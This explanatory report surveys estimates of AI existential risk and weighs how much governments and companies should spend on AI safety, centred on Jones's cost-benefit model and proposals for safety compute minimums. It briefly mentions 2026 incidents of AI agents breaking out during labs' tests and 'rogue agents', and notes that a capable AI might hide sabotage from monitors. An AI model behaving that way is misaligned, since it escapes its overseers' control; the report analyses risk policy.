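Estimates also differ because of who chooses to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, which adapted the first question from 2023. Before the event began, the audience's mean answer was 50.5 per cent, three times the researchers' mean. People who attend an evening event about AI risk are presumably more worried than most, though advances in AI since 2023 and the organisers' small changes to the wording may also explain some of the difference.

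Selection may also affect panels of experts. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a one in four chance that the smaller disaster, if it ever happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62 per cent chance that it happens at all gives roughly 16 per cent. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues questioned gave a higher figure for a single category of risk by late 2030, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. Part of the gap may come from comparing a mean with medians, and the definition used by Saeri and colleagues also included harms such as the collapse of democracy. But the two groups probably also differ in how worried they are.

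It is not obvious who counts as an expert on this subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many people highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Safety specialists know the arguments better, but many chose the field because they already found those arguments convincing.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers, and the experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. These results give no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk. Skill at predicting the next three years also may not carry over to the next 75.

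Some evidence suggests that forecasters underestimate the pace of AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. AI solved one in September 2026. A single early success does not prove the forecast wrong, but underestimating the pace would matter, because the panel's estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and its estimate of the risk by 2030 is more than 12 times as high.

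Discussion does not necessarily bring people's estimates closer together either. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger worked together to find out why. The median member of the worried group gave a 32 per cent chance that more than 60 per cent of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave a 1 per cent chance.

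### How the median and the mean can lead to different policies

Suppose ten researchers estimate the risk of catastrophe at 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 8, 20, 40 and 80 per cent. Their median is 5 per cent and their mean is 16.2 per cent, as in the 2023 survey. A government is considering a programme that would remove a tenth of the risk, and thinks it worth the cost only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least one percentage point. A minister who uses the median expects a reduction of half a point and rejects the programme, while one who uses the mean expects 1.6 points and approves it.

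The mean is the better guide to expected losses if all ten researchers deserve equal trust, because the few with high estimates may be right. But a few people's answers can change it a lot. Without the researcher who answered 80 per cent, the mean falls to 9.1 per cent, the expected reduction falls to 0.9 points, and the second minister rejects the programme too. Anyone who bases a budget on the mean should find out who gave the highest answers and why.

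### Warnings from inside the industry

Some of the people building AI give high estimates. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The same paper quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Elon Musk of xAI, who called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation. Musk has suggested he takes part in the AI race because it would go on without him.

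In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had helped to train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 per cent. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that he also said the risk from present models is low. His estimate is twice the 2026 expert panel's median for a lesser catastrophe by 2050, even assuming rapid AI progress.

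Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, said that a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate the chance, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

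Individual estimates are even harder to compare than surveys. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from 10 to 99.9 per cent, but warns that many of the people it cites give no time span and that they mean different things by "doom". Staff at frontier labs have seen models and incidents that outsiders have not, so their warnings are worth taking seriously. But they are a self-selected group, and their close view of today's models does not show them the behaviour of much more capable ones.

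### The sceptics' case

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on the same methods as Hinton, considers the risk of an existential catastrophe effectively zero. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more detailed sceptical argument in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. After a method is invented, companies must turn it into useful products, and people and organisations must change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors because they first had to reorganise production around them.

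Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, such as in hospitals and power stations, because regulators and managers there demand evidence of safety. This would give society time to notice failures and correct them. They also distinguish intelligence from power. A very capable system can do only what its access to money, machines and networks allows, and people decide how much access it gets. They doubt that anyone can put a useful probability on extinction, since there are no past cases or tested theory to base it on. They prefer resilience, which helps under many assumptions, to drastic restrictions that make sense only if one assumption is correct.

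The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) summarises other optimists' view that even a very strong AI would need people to build and control physical things for it, which would make the worst attempts easy to stop. They add that most predicted disasters, such as the Y2K computer bug, never happened because people fixed the problems in time.

The Y2K example also supports spending, because companies and governments spent a great deal on repairing their software. The argument about slow adoption is stronger for hospitals than for the frontier labs, which adopt their own models quickly. The 2026 break-ins happened during the labs' own tests, so caution among customers could not have prevented them. But people stopped the break-ins and added safeguards afterwards, which is how sceptics expect society to cope.

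President Trump has dismissed the calls for a slowdown without estimating the risk. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September he said "negative forces" were raising the subject when they shouldn't be, and that the government could add guardrails while staying ahead of China. About two weeks later he signed the voluntary accord on AI safety. His point about China concerns the drawbacks of slowing down, and whether it is right doesn't depend on how likely a disaster is. Some critics also suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to attract rules that would keep out new competitors. That is a reason to be careful with chief executives' statements, but the suspicion fits Coxon poorly, since he gave up his job.

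### Public opinion and the incidents of 2026

More than half of adults in the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, according to polling by Public First reported in Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. In some of these countries the share was almost two-thirds. The firm polled 2,064 American adults between 13 and 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent of them thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one.

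The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for a probability rather than a rating such as "moderate risk". They gave the smaller AI disaster a 35 per cent chance by 2050, well below the experts' 62 per cent.

Answers to policy questions are just as sensitive to wording. In mid-September, 55 per cent of Americans told CBS News and YouGov that AI companies should slow down or stop development. About a week later, Quinnipiac University found 77 per cent in favour, but its question added "until their safety can be evaluated" to both options.

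Evidence is mixed on whether the year's incidents changed people's minds. In January, before the disclosures, a Fox News poll found that 59 per cent of registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. In October, 71 per cent of registered voters told The Economist and YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. The questions differ slightly, so the real change may be smaller or larger than 12 points.

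The share of liberals who worry about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Some of that rise may have come before the incidents. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March. Even after a summer of news about rogue agents, respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity (52 per cent) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33 per cent). The September polls also came within weeks of the resignations and warnings, so it is unclear how much the incidents affected the results and how much the publicity did.

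Less is known about how experts reacted, because the 2026 panel finished about six weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. In early October the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI's long-term effect to be good. The sample is small, and the survey cannot show whether opinions changed because there are no answers to the same questions from before the summer.

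### Whether spending would prevent a catastrophe

Even if the risk is high, spending more money may not reduce it much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the chance of catastrophe above 95 per cent. He argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. Someone who agrees with him might expect another £100 million of alignment research to achieve almost nothing, and prefer a ban on building such AI.

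Unusually, Saeri and colleagues asked experts both how large the risks of AI are and how far precautions would reduce them. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. If governments and companies adopted "pragmatic mitigations", only five risks stayed above 10 per cent, among them dangerous capabilities and AI-assisted weapons and cyber-attacks, but all 24 stayed above 5 per cent. The experts' answers don't include the cost of the precautions, so economists such as Charles Jones, who calculates how much the world should spend, still have to assume how much safety each dollar buys.

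A low estimate can also depend on future spending. Some forecasters on the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If governments cited those forecasts as a reason not to prepare, the protective rules that the forecasts assume would become less likely.

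## How much spending the risk would justify

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has estimated that the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of its GDP each year, or more than $310 billion, on reducing the chance that AI wipes out humanity. He bases this on the high value that governments place on saving a life. However, his model appears to leave out most of the cost of the spending. With the full cost included, a 1 per cent risk would justify no spending under his main assumptions, while a 5 per cent risk would justify about 8 per cent of GDP a year. The answer also depends on how much spending can reduce the risk, which nobody has measured.

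### The price of a 1 per cent risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with the value of a statistical life, which American agencies set at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure applies to small risks spread across many people. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

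At that rate, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death. American GDP per person is about $85,000, so this is more than a year's income. If the danger would come sometime in the next 20 years, the person could pay $5,000 a year, a little under 6 per cent of GDP per person. Jones rounds this to 5 per cent.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so it is an upper limit on spending. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a result from computer security research that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection never exceeds about 37 per cent of the expected loss, because the last weaknesses are the most expensive to remove. If the same rule held for AI risk, the most each person should pay would be $37,000, or about 2 per cent of GDP a year for 20 years.

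Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP by limiting economic activity when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high, which suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. Jones and two colleagues had earlier calculated that Americans would have paid 28 per cent of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

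Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4 per cent to be the right amount. Losing 4 per cent of GDP once is also much cheaper than losing it every year for a decade. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) adds that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and that governments that paid for vaccines could give them to their own citizens first. By contrast, a country that makes AI safer also protects people in countries that paid nothing.

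### Jones's model

To find the best amount to spend, Jones treats society as one typical person who divides an income, y, between consumption, c, and safety, x. The person tries to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the well-being from present consumption. δ(x) is the probability of extinction, which falls as safety spending x rises, so 1 − δ(x) is the chance of survival. V is the well-being over the rest of the person's life, and β reduces it slightly because people care less about the future than the present.

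Spending is at its best level when another dollar would do equal good as consumption or as safety:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the well-being from one more dollar of consumption. On the right, −δ′(x) is the fall in the probability of extinction from one more dollar of safety spending. Jones rearranges this condition into a more convenient form:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

In this version, s is the share of income spent on safety and δ is the remaining risk. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption. If η is 0.01 and the risk is 1 per cent, the right side of the equation is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, and the best share is about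 1.8 per cent of GDP.

In reality η changes with the amount already spent. For his detailed results, Jones therefore assumes a particular relationship between spending and risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

No amount of money can remove the first part of the risk. The second part shrinks as spending grows, at a rate set by α. Jones calculates α as −T × ln(1 − ξ), using two numbers, ξ and T, that are easier to picture.

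| Symbol | Meaning | Main case | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Probability of extinction with no safety spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| φ | Share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| T | Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
| v | Value of a remaining life today, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
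| θ | How quickly extra consumption loses its value | 2 | Fixed |
| β | Weight on the future, for each year of delay | 0.99 | Fixed |

With income set at 1, the best share satisfies

e^(αs) = α × φ × δ₀ × v × (1 − s)^θ

In the main case α is 6.93. The value of life falls from 180 to 122, because a 40-year-old with 40 years left today will have only 30 left when the danger arrives, and Jones discounts those years slightly. This gives 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 = 4.23. Both sides of the equation then equal about 3 when s is 0.158, so the best share in the model is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. If the initial risk is half as large, 4.23 becomes 2.1 and the best share falls to 8.3 per cent.

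### His results

The table shows what happens when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best share of GDP each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
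| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending can justify a smaller budget. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80 per cent of the removable risk instead of half, the best share of GDP to spend falls from 15.8 to 12.5 per cent, because a given reduction in risk then takes less money.

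Jones also ran 10 million simulations, each with assumptions drawn at random from the ranges above. He repeated them giving some weight to future generations, and then with initial risks of up to 10 per cent.

| Simulations | Average best share | Best share is zero | Best share is at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present generation only | 8.1% | 33.1% of runs | 65.1% of runs |
| One future generation counts too | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
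| Initial risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

The best amount to spend is zero when even the first dollar brings less than a dollar of benefit. In Jones's approximation, this happens when ξ × T × φ × δ₀ × v is below 1. The product is about 3 in the main case, but it falls to 0.6 if spending is one-fifth as effective, so the best amount is then zero. The best amount is also zero if the initial risk is 0.1 per cent.

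### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

These results conflict with the simple calculation. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person. Even removing the entire 1 per cent risk would be worth only $100,000.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. In Jones's equation, ten years of spending reduce the risk, but the person gives up only one year's consumption to pay for it. Including the full cost means dividing the right side by T, the number of years of spending, which reduces it from 4.23 to 0.42 in the main case. The left side is never below 1, so the best share to spend is zero.

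The table applies both versions to different risks and keeps the other assumptions from the main case.

| Initial risk | Best annual share, Jones's equation | Best annual share, full cost included |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

Large budgets can still be justified when the full cost is included, but only at a higher risk. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 per cent, and the best amount reaches 1 per cent of GDP at a risk of about 2.6 per cent. Counting one future generation justifies spending about 5 per cent of GDP even if the risk is only 1 per cent. Jones reports that spending nothing is best in a third of the simulations, and including the full cost would raise that share.

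The probability therefore matters more than Jones's own results suggest. Experts commonly give estimates above and below 2.4 per cent, and few of these refer to the next ten years. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, warns in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that the wording of surveys may have raised the estimates. He quotes a former president of a leading AI association who complained that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already fear extinction.

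The best share of GDP to spend also falls the further away the danger is. With a 10 per cent risk and the full cost included, it is about 28 per cent if the danger is five years away, 16 per cent at ten years and 6 per cent at 20 years. A longer wait gives people more years in which to pay and leaves those now alive with fewer years of life to protect.

### How much safety a dollar buys

In his main case, Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. He chose this figure as a plausible middle value, not from data, and tested a very wide range around it. In his slides, Lashkari questions the value of 0.01 that Jones uses for effectiveness in his simpler calculation. That value implies that a person should spend about $1,000, while the detailed model gives nearly $14,000 a year.

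A low estimate of how much spending a whole year's GDP would reduce the risk is a poor guide to the value of smaller programmes. In Jones's equation, the first billion dollars reduce the risk only about 1.4 times as much as the average billion in a year's GDP. The real ratio is probably higher, because the first billion can pay for the most promising research and the most obvious precautions. Optimal spending in the model can therefore be zero even when a modest programme would be well worth its cost.

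A break-even calculation avoids this problem. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Spending $100 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by at least one in 34,000, or about 0.003 percentage points. The $160 million grant to the alignment group Resolution would need to lower it by about one in 21 million. Some programmes may fail to meet even these low thresholds, because they have no effect or because they increase the risk by making AI more capable.

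In slides from August 2025, Jones says that spending $100 billion, about a third of 1 per cent of GDP, is straightforward to justify. But under his main assumptions, that sum would lower the risk by only about 0.001 percentage points, a little over a third of the reduction needed to break even. The first $100 billion would have to be about three times as effective as those assumptions imply. That seems possible, but it can't be determined from the $10 million value of life.

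Some evidence about effectiveness exists, but none of it shows how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk of catastrophe. The British institute's tests of safeguards and Anthropic's alignment experiments measured improvements in AI models, not reductions in that risk, and the estimates that Saeri and colleagues collected leave out costs. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, and bases the figure in his model on another group's judgments.

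The benefits of asteroid defence are easier to measure than those of AI safety research. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path. Engineers can measure how far the asteroid moved and calculate whether the same push would divert a similar one heading for a city. AI safety researchers have no comparable test, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that a better-aligned model avoided.

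Researchers could still measure part of how spending affects safety. A funder could give randomly chosen teams different budgets for building monitors, then plant sabotage in the work of AI agents and measure how much each team's monitor catches. Companies could check whether better scores in these tests go with fewer real incidents. Forecasters could show that they are reliable by predicting the number of smaller incidents, then estimate how much a given improvement lowers the chance of catastrophe.

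Suppose another $50 million raises the share of planted sabotage that a monitor catches from 80 to 90 per cent, halving the number of misses. Suppose also that forecasters put the risk of extinction at 1 per cent and attribute a tenth of it to such misses. Halving them would then lower the risk by 0.05 percentage points, which is worth $1.7 trillion at $10 million per American life. The spending would be justified even if the forecasters had overestimated the benefit by a factor of 10,000. But the test measured only how much planted sabotage the monitor catches, and a highly capable AI might hide its sabotage in ways that nobody thought to plant.

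Uncertainty could justify either more or less spending. Lashkari suggests that society might be averse to ambiguity, meaning that it plans for the worst of several plausible probabilities. A planner who fears that the risk is 10 per cent rather than 1 per cent would spend more, but one who fears that safety research does not work would spend less or look for another way to reduce the risk.

### Whether the value of a life can price extinction

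The $3,400 trillion in the break-even calculation is about seven times the world's total wealth, which *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts at $487 trillion. Americans could never pay that much to avoid certain death. The value of a statistical life is a price for small reductions in risk, and people become less able to pay it as the risk grows. Jones's model accounts for this through θ, which makes each further cut in consumption more painful than the last. Because the break-even figures leave this out, they work best for programmes that cost each person little.

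*The Loss of Control Playbook* also describes methods that put a lower cost on extinction. One uses the world's total wealth, which leaves out everything people value about being alive except their property. Another, from the legal scholar Richard Posner, values each life at only $50,000. Governments already spend far more than that to save a life, so it would be odd to use the figure for AI alone.

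Lashkari and Chevalier both ask whether extinction is just the sum of all individual deaths. It could be worse, since it also ends every family, culture and project that people expect to outlive them. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that when one person dies, other people can still have children and continue the species, which is impossible once everyone is dead. They therefore think humanity may be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk their own lives.

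Governments, though, often spend as if extinction mattered less. Chevalier estimates that American asteroid defence cost at most $3 billion and lowered the chance of a collision that would kill the whole population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. That prevented about 4,000 expected deaths, at $750,000 each. Jones would value those lives at $7.5 million each over a similar period.

Chevalier offers two explanations. People may really consider extinction less bad than the sum of the deaths, or they may find it hard to judge very small probabilities. The second seems more likely, because in a 2023 survey only 9 per cent of Americans opposed asteroid defence. A low budget also doesn't show what a government should spend, which is Jones's question.

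Even Chevalier's lower figure of $750,000 a life would justify a lot of spending. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk is worth $7,500 per person, or $375 a year for 20 years. That comes to almost $130 billion a year for the whole American population. This is again the most it would be worth spending to remove the entire risk, so the best budget would be smaller.

If one country makes AI safer, every other country benefits and has less reason to spend its own money. Chevalier finds this pattern in asteroid defence, where the United States and Europe provide almost all the funding. She expects the problem to be worse for AI, because countries also earn money from developing the technology quickly. Countries could share the cost through international agreements, but a government that counts only its own citizens' lives will still spend less than would be best for the world.

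### Counting future generations

Most of Jones's results leave out people not yet born. When he does include future generations, he adds only as many people as are alive today, although humanity could last for thousands of generations. Counting all of those future people could justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today, and no democratic government is likely to accept that. Shulman and Thornley therefore argue that governments should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which already supports much more spending on catastrophic risks.

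Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that a high estimate of the risk can weaken the case for protecting the distant future. If humanity faces a 20 per cent chance of extinction every century, it will survive about four more centuries on average, compared with about 99 if the chance is 1 per cent. Preventing extinction this century therefore saves a much shorter future, on average, when the risk in every century is high.

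Jones avoids this problem by assuming that the danger comes once and that humanity is safe from AI afterwards. That could be true if people solve alignment permanently. It is less plausible if every new generation of models brings new dangers. The spending would then have to continue for much longer than ten years.

### How fast the field can grow

Jones's model assumes that society can begin spending the best amount immediately, but the AI safety field would struggle to do so. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about 400 people worldwide worked on alignment in 2022. At $1 million per researcher for wages and compute, $310 billion would pay for 310,000 researchers for a year. Starting from 400 people and doubling every year, the field would need almost ten years to reach that size. It has grown since 2022 but is still short of people.

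Rapid growth in spending could also do harm. A commenter on the online forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (three OOMs, or orders of magnitude, are a factor of 1,000) asks how much risk reduction Jones assumes per dollar. The commenter notes that people in the field often accuse one another of making the danger worse, and fears that spending $100 billion a year would increase it overall. New money could attract projects that relabel capability research as safety, and experienced researchers might spend their time managing grants.

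The field could absorb more money in three ways. Compute can replace some human labour, if people can trust AI systems to do safety research. Funders can pay for training now and for larger projects later. Most importantly, they can fund resilience work, which can use people and equipment from established industries, though it helps less against loss of control than against misuse.

It would be sensible to increase spending in stages rather than spend the same share every year. Lashkari similarly argues that society will learn more about the danger and the remedies as AI develops. But waiting for certainty would be risky if the danger is only a few years away. Early spending on training and measurement would also make later spending more effective, even if the first projects reduced the risk only slightly.

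Raising the money may be easier than finding people to do the work. Lashkari notes that the United States already spends between 0.6 and 1.2 per cent of GDP on limiting climate change, so a country can devote about 1 per cent of its income to a long-term threat. Climate policy, however, has clearer evidence about what works, and large industries that can build solar panels and power lines.

### Slowing down instead of spending

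Some economists doubt that safety spending is the right tool. *I think we will be ok*, by Gans, says the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically. Gans thinks this will not happen because AI is too valuable. Lashkari adds that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops, so it is hard to decide how much to spend on safety without also deciding how fast AI should develop.

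A delay costs little public money, but it lowers GDP. If AI adds one percentage point to economic growth each year, a one-year delay leaves GDP about 1 per cent lower in every later year for as long as the extra growth would have lasted. This loss is about as large as the minimum Jones recommends for safety spending, and it could last longer than ten years. A delay is better only if it reduces the risk by more than spending the same amount on safety would.

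Delaying AI can also lead to more deaths if AI would have cured diseases. Jones's slides summarise his earlier work on whether to stop AI or accept a one-time risk of extinction in return for economic growth of 10 per cent a year. If people value every doubling of their income equally, they should accept a risk of up to 33 per cent. If extra income loses its value faster, the limit falls to 2 per cent or less. Even these more cautious people should accept a risk of about 25 per cent if AI also halves death rates, because they are already likely to die of something AI could cure.

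Growiec and Prettner set a much stricter limit on acceptable risk, partly because their main case leaves out medical benefits. They assume that AI would raise growth to 30 per cent a year and that the value of extra consumption falls fairly quickly as people get richer. On these assumptions, they conclude that society should build AI that can do all human work only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28 per cent. The limit is this low because most people already have enough that staying alive matters more than becoming vastly richer.

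Growiec and Prettner calculate that, if nobody can stop AI, society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year to avoid even a 1 per cent immediate risk and a similar risk 50 years later. They conclude that the world is spending far too little on safety. Like Jones's $100,000, however, the 10 per cent is what complete protection would be worth, so it is a sensible budget only if money can buy something close to that.

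In an interview with Gilson (2026), published by Stanford's business school, Jones describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company would prefer that everyone slowed down, but gains by continuing whatever its rivals do. He suggests taxing the chips used for AI, which would make racing more expensive and could also pay for safety research.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. Both face disaster if capabilities get too far ahead of safety. The firms always race when the danger is low and always hold back when it is high. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. Holding back becomes harder if firms can hide their progress until they release a model. Paying inspectors to check what companies have built could therefore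 make a slowdown easier to sustain, for a tiny fraction of the sums in Jones's model.

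## Proposals to reserve a fixed share for safety

Competing AI companies may spend less on safety than they would if each could trust the others to spend more. Some researchers therefore want governments to require a minimum, with suggestions ranging from 5 per cent of a company's compute to a third of research budgets. In an economic model by Gan, moving compute from serving customers to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75 per cent to 51 per cent, or from an assumed 25 per cent to 14 per cent. The model includes only one company. Governments setting a minimum would also have to deal with research that makes AI both safer and more capable, rivals abroad, and the suspicion that leading companies want to shut out competitors.

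### Why a company may spend too little

A company that makes AI safer pays the whole cost, while its rivals and the public share the benefit. It may also fall behind if it takes the money or compute from capability research.

Suppose two firms can each run a safety programme that costs $6 billion. Each programme lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin both firms, a reduction worth $4 billion to each firm. If only one firm runs a programme, it also loses $10 billion of business to the other.

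| | B runs a programme | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A runs a programme** | Both gain $2 billion | A loses $12 billion, B gains $14 billion |
| **A does not** | A gains $14 billion, B loses $12 billion | No change |

A is better off without a programme whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So neither firm runs one, although both would gain if both did.

Either cause can be enough by itself to stop a firm from paying for the programme. Even if it had no business at stake, a firm acting alone would lose $2 billion, because half of the benefit goes to its rival. If the programme cost only $3 billion, each firm would be willing to pay for its own, but the fear of losing $10 billion of business would stop it. The firms also ignore what a programme is worth to everyone else, so even a deal that suited both of them could leave the public with too little protection.

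*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that companies do safety research together. If two firms split the cost of a $6 billion programme, each would pay $3 billion for a benefit worth $4 billion, and neither would fall behind. They would still have to agree on which secrets to share.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The racing labs get through this period in 18 months, while a common rule that served their joint interests would stretch it to 69 months. In the main case, Gan attributes about 65 per cent of the extra risk to the contest for business, and the rest to each lab's neglect of the danger it creates for the others.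 This split results from how Gan set up the model and is not a measurement. Gan assumed that the labs put half of their compute into capability research, then made the contest strong enough to explain that choice.

Companies have some reasons to pay for safety without being required to. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, says they could face huge legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyber-attack, and that customers already avoid unpredictable models (Townhall, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). This is a good reason to expect spending on faults that customers notice or courts can trace, but a weaker reason to expect it on the gravest risks, because no company could pay for the damage from a global catastrophe.

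### What the proposals would require

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. These budgets cover wages as well as compute, so a company could meet the target by hiring people. But "ethical use" could include work that does little to prevent a catastrophe.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests that companies use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and give at least 25 per cent to safety research that they publish or to non-profit safety groups. That would leave at most 5 per cent for capability research. Twenty-five per cent of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 would be about $2.5 billion, compared with the rough estimate of $430 million for its present safety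 work.

The limit on capability research would slow AI considerably. According to Gan's equation for the pace of research, cutting capability research from 50 to 5 per cent of compute would lengthen the takeoff period from 18 months to about 33. The period would less than double despite the tenfold cut, because extra compute brings diminishing returns and a slower company has more chips by the time it reaches each stage.

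The AI Futures Project would start the safety minimum at about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm even if companies effectively spent all of it on capability research. The government would raise the minimum once the rules worked. The group would eventually prefer to limit risk directly, for example to 1 per cent a month, once outside assessors had learned to estimate it reliably.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) is a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It proposes that CAISI, the American testing office, define danger thresholds for automated AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would consider encouraging it to move staff and compute to safety, resilience or the wider use of existing AI. Possible thresholds include an AI system finding an efficient way to break widely used encryption,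 or a misalignment incident that does more than a stated amount of harm.

Fist and colleagues do not think automation justifies moving resources yet. Waiting avoids a large cost if the danger never appears, but it depends on noticing the danger in time. They would therefore prepare now by giving CAISI at least $84 million a year. CAISI could also sign contracts with companies, for instance to subsidise compute for their alignment teams.

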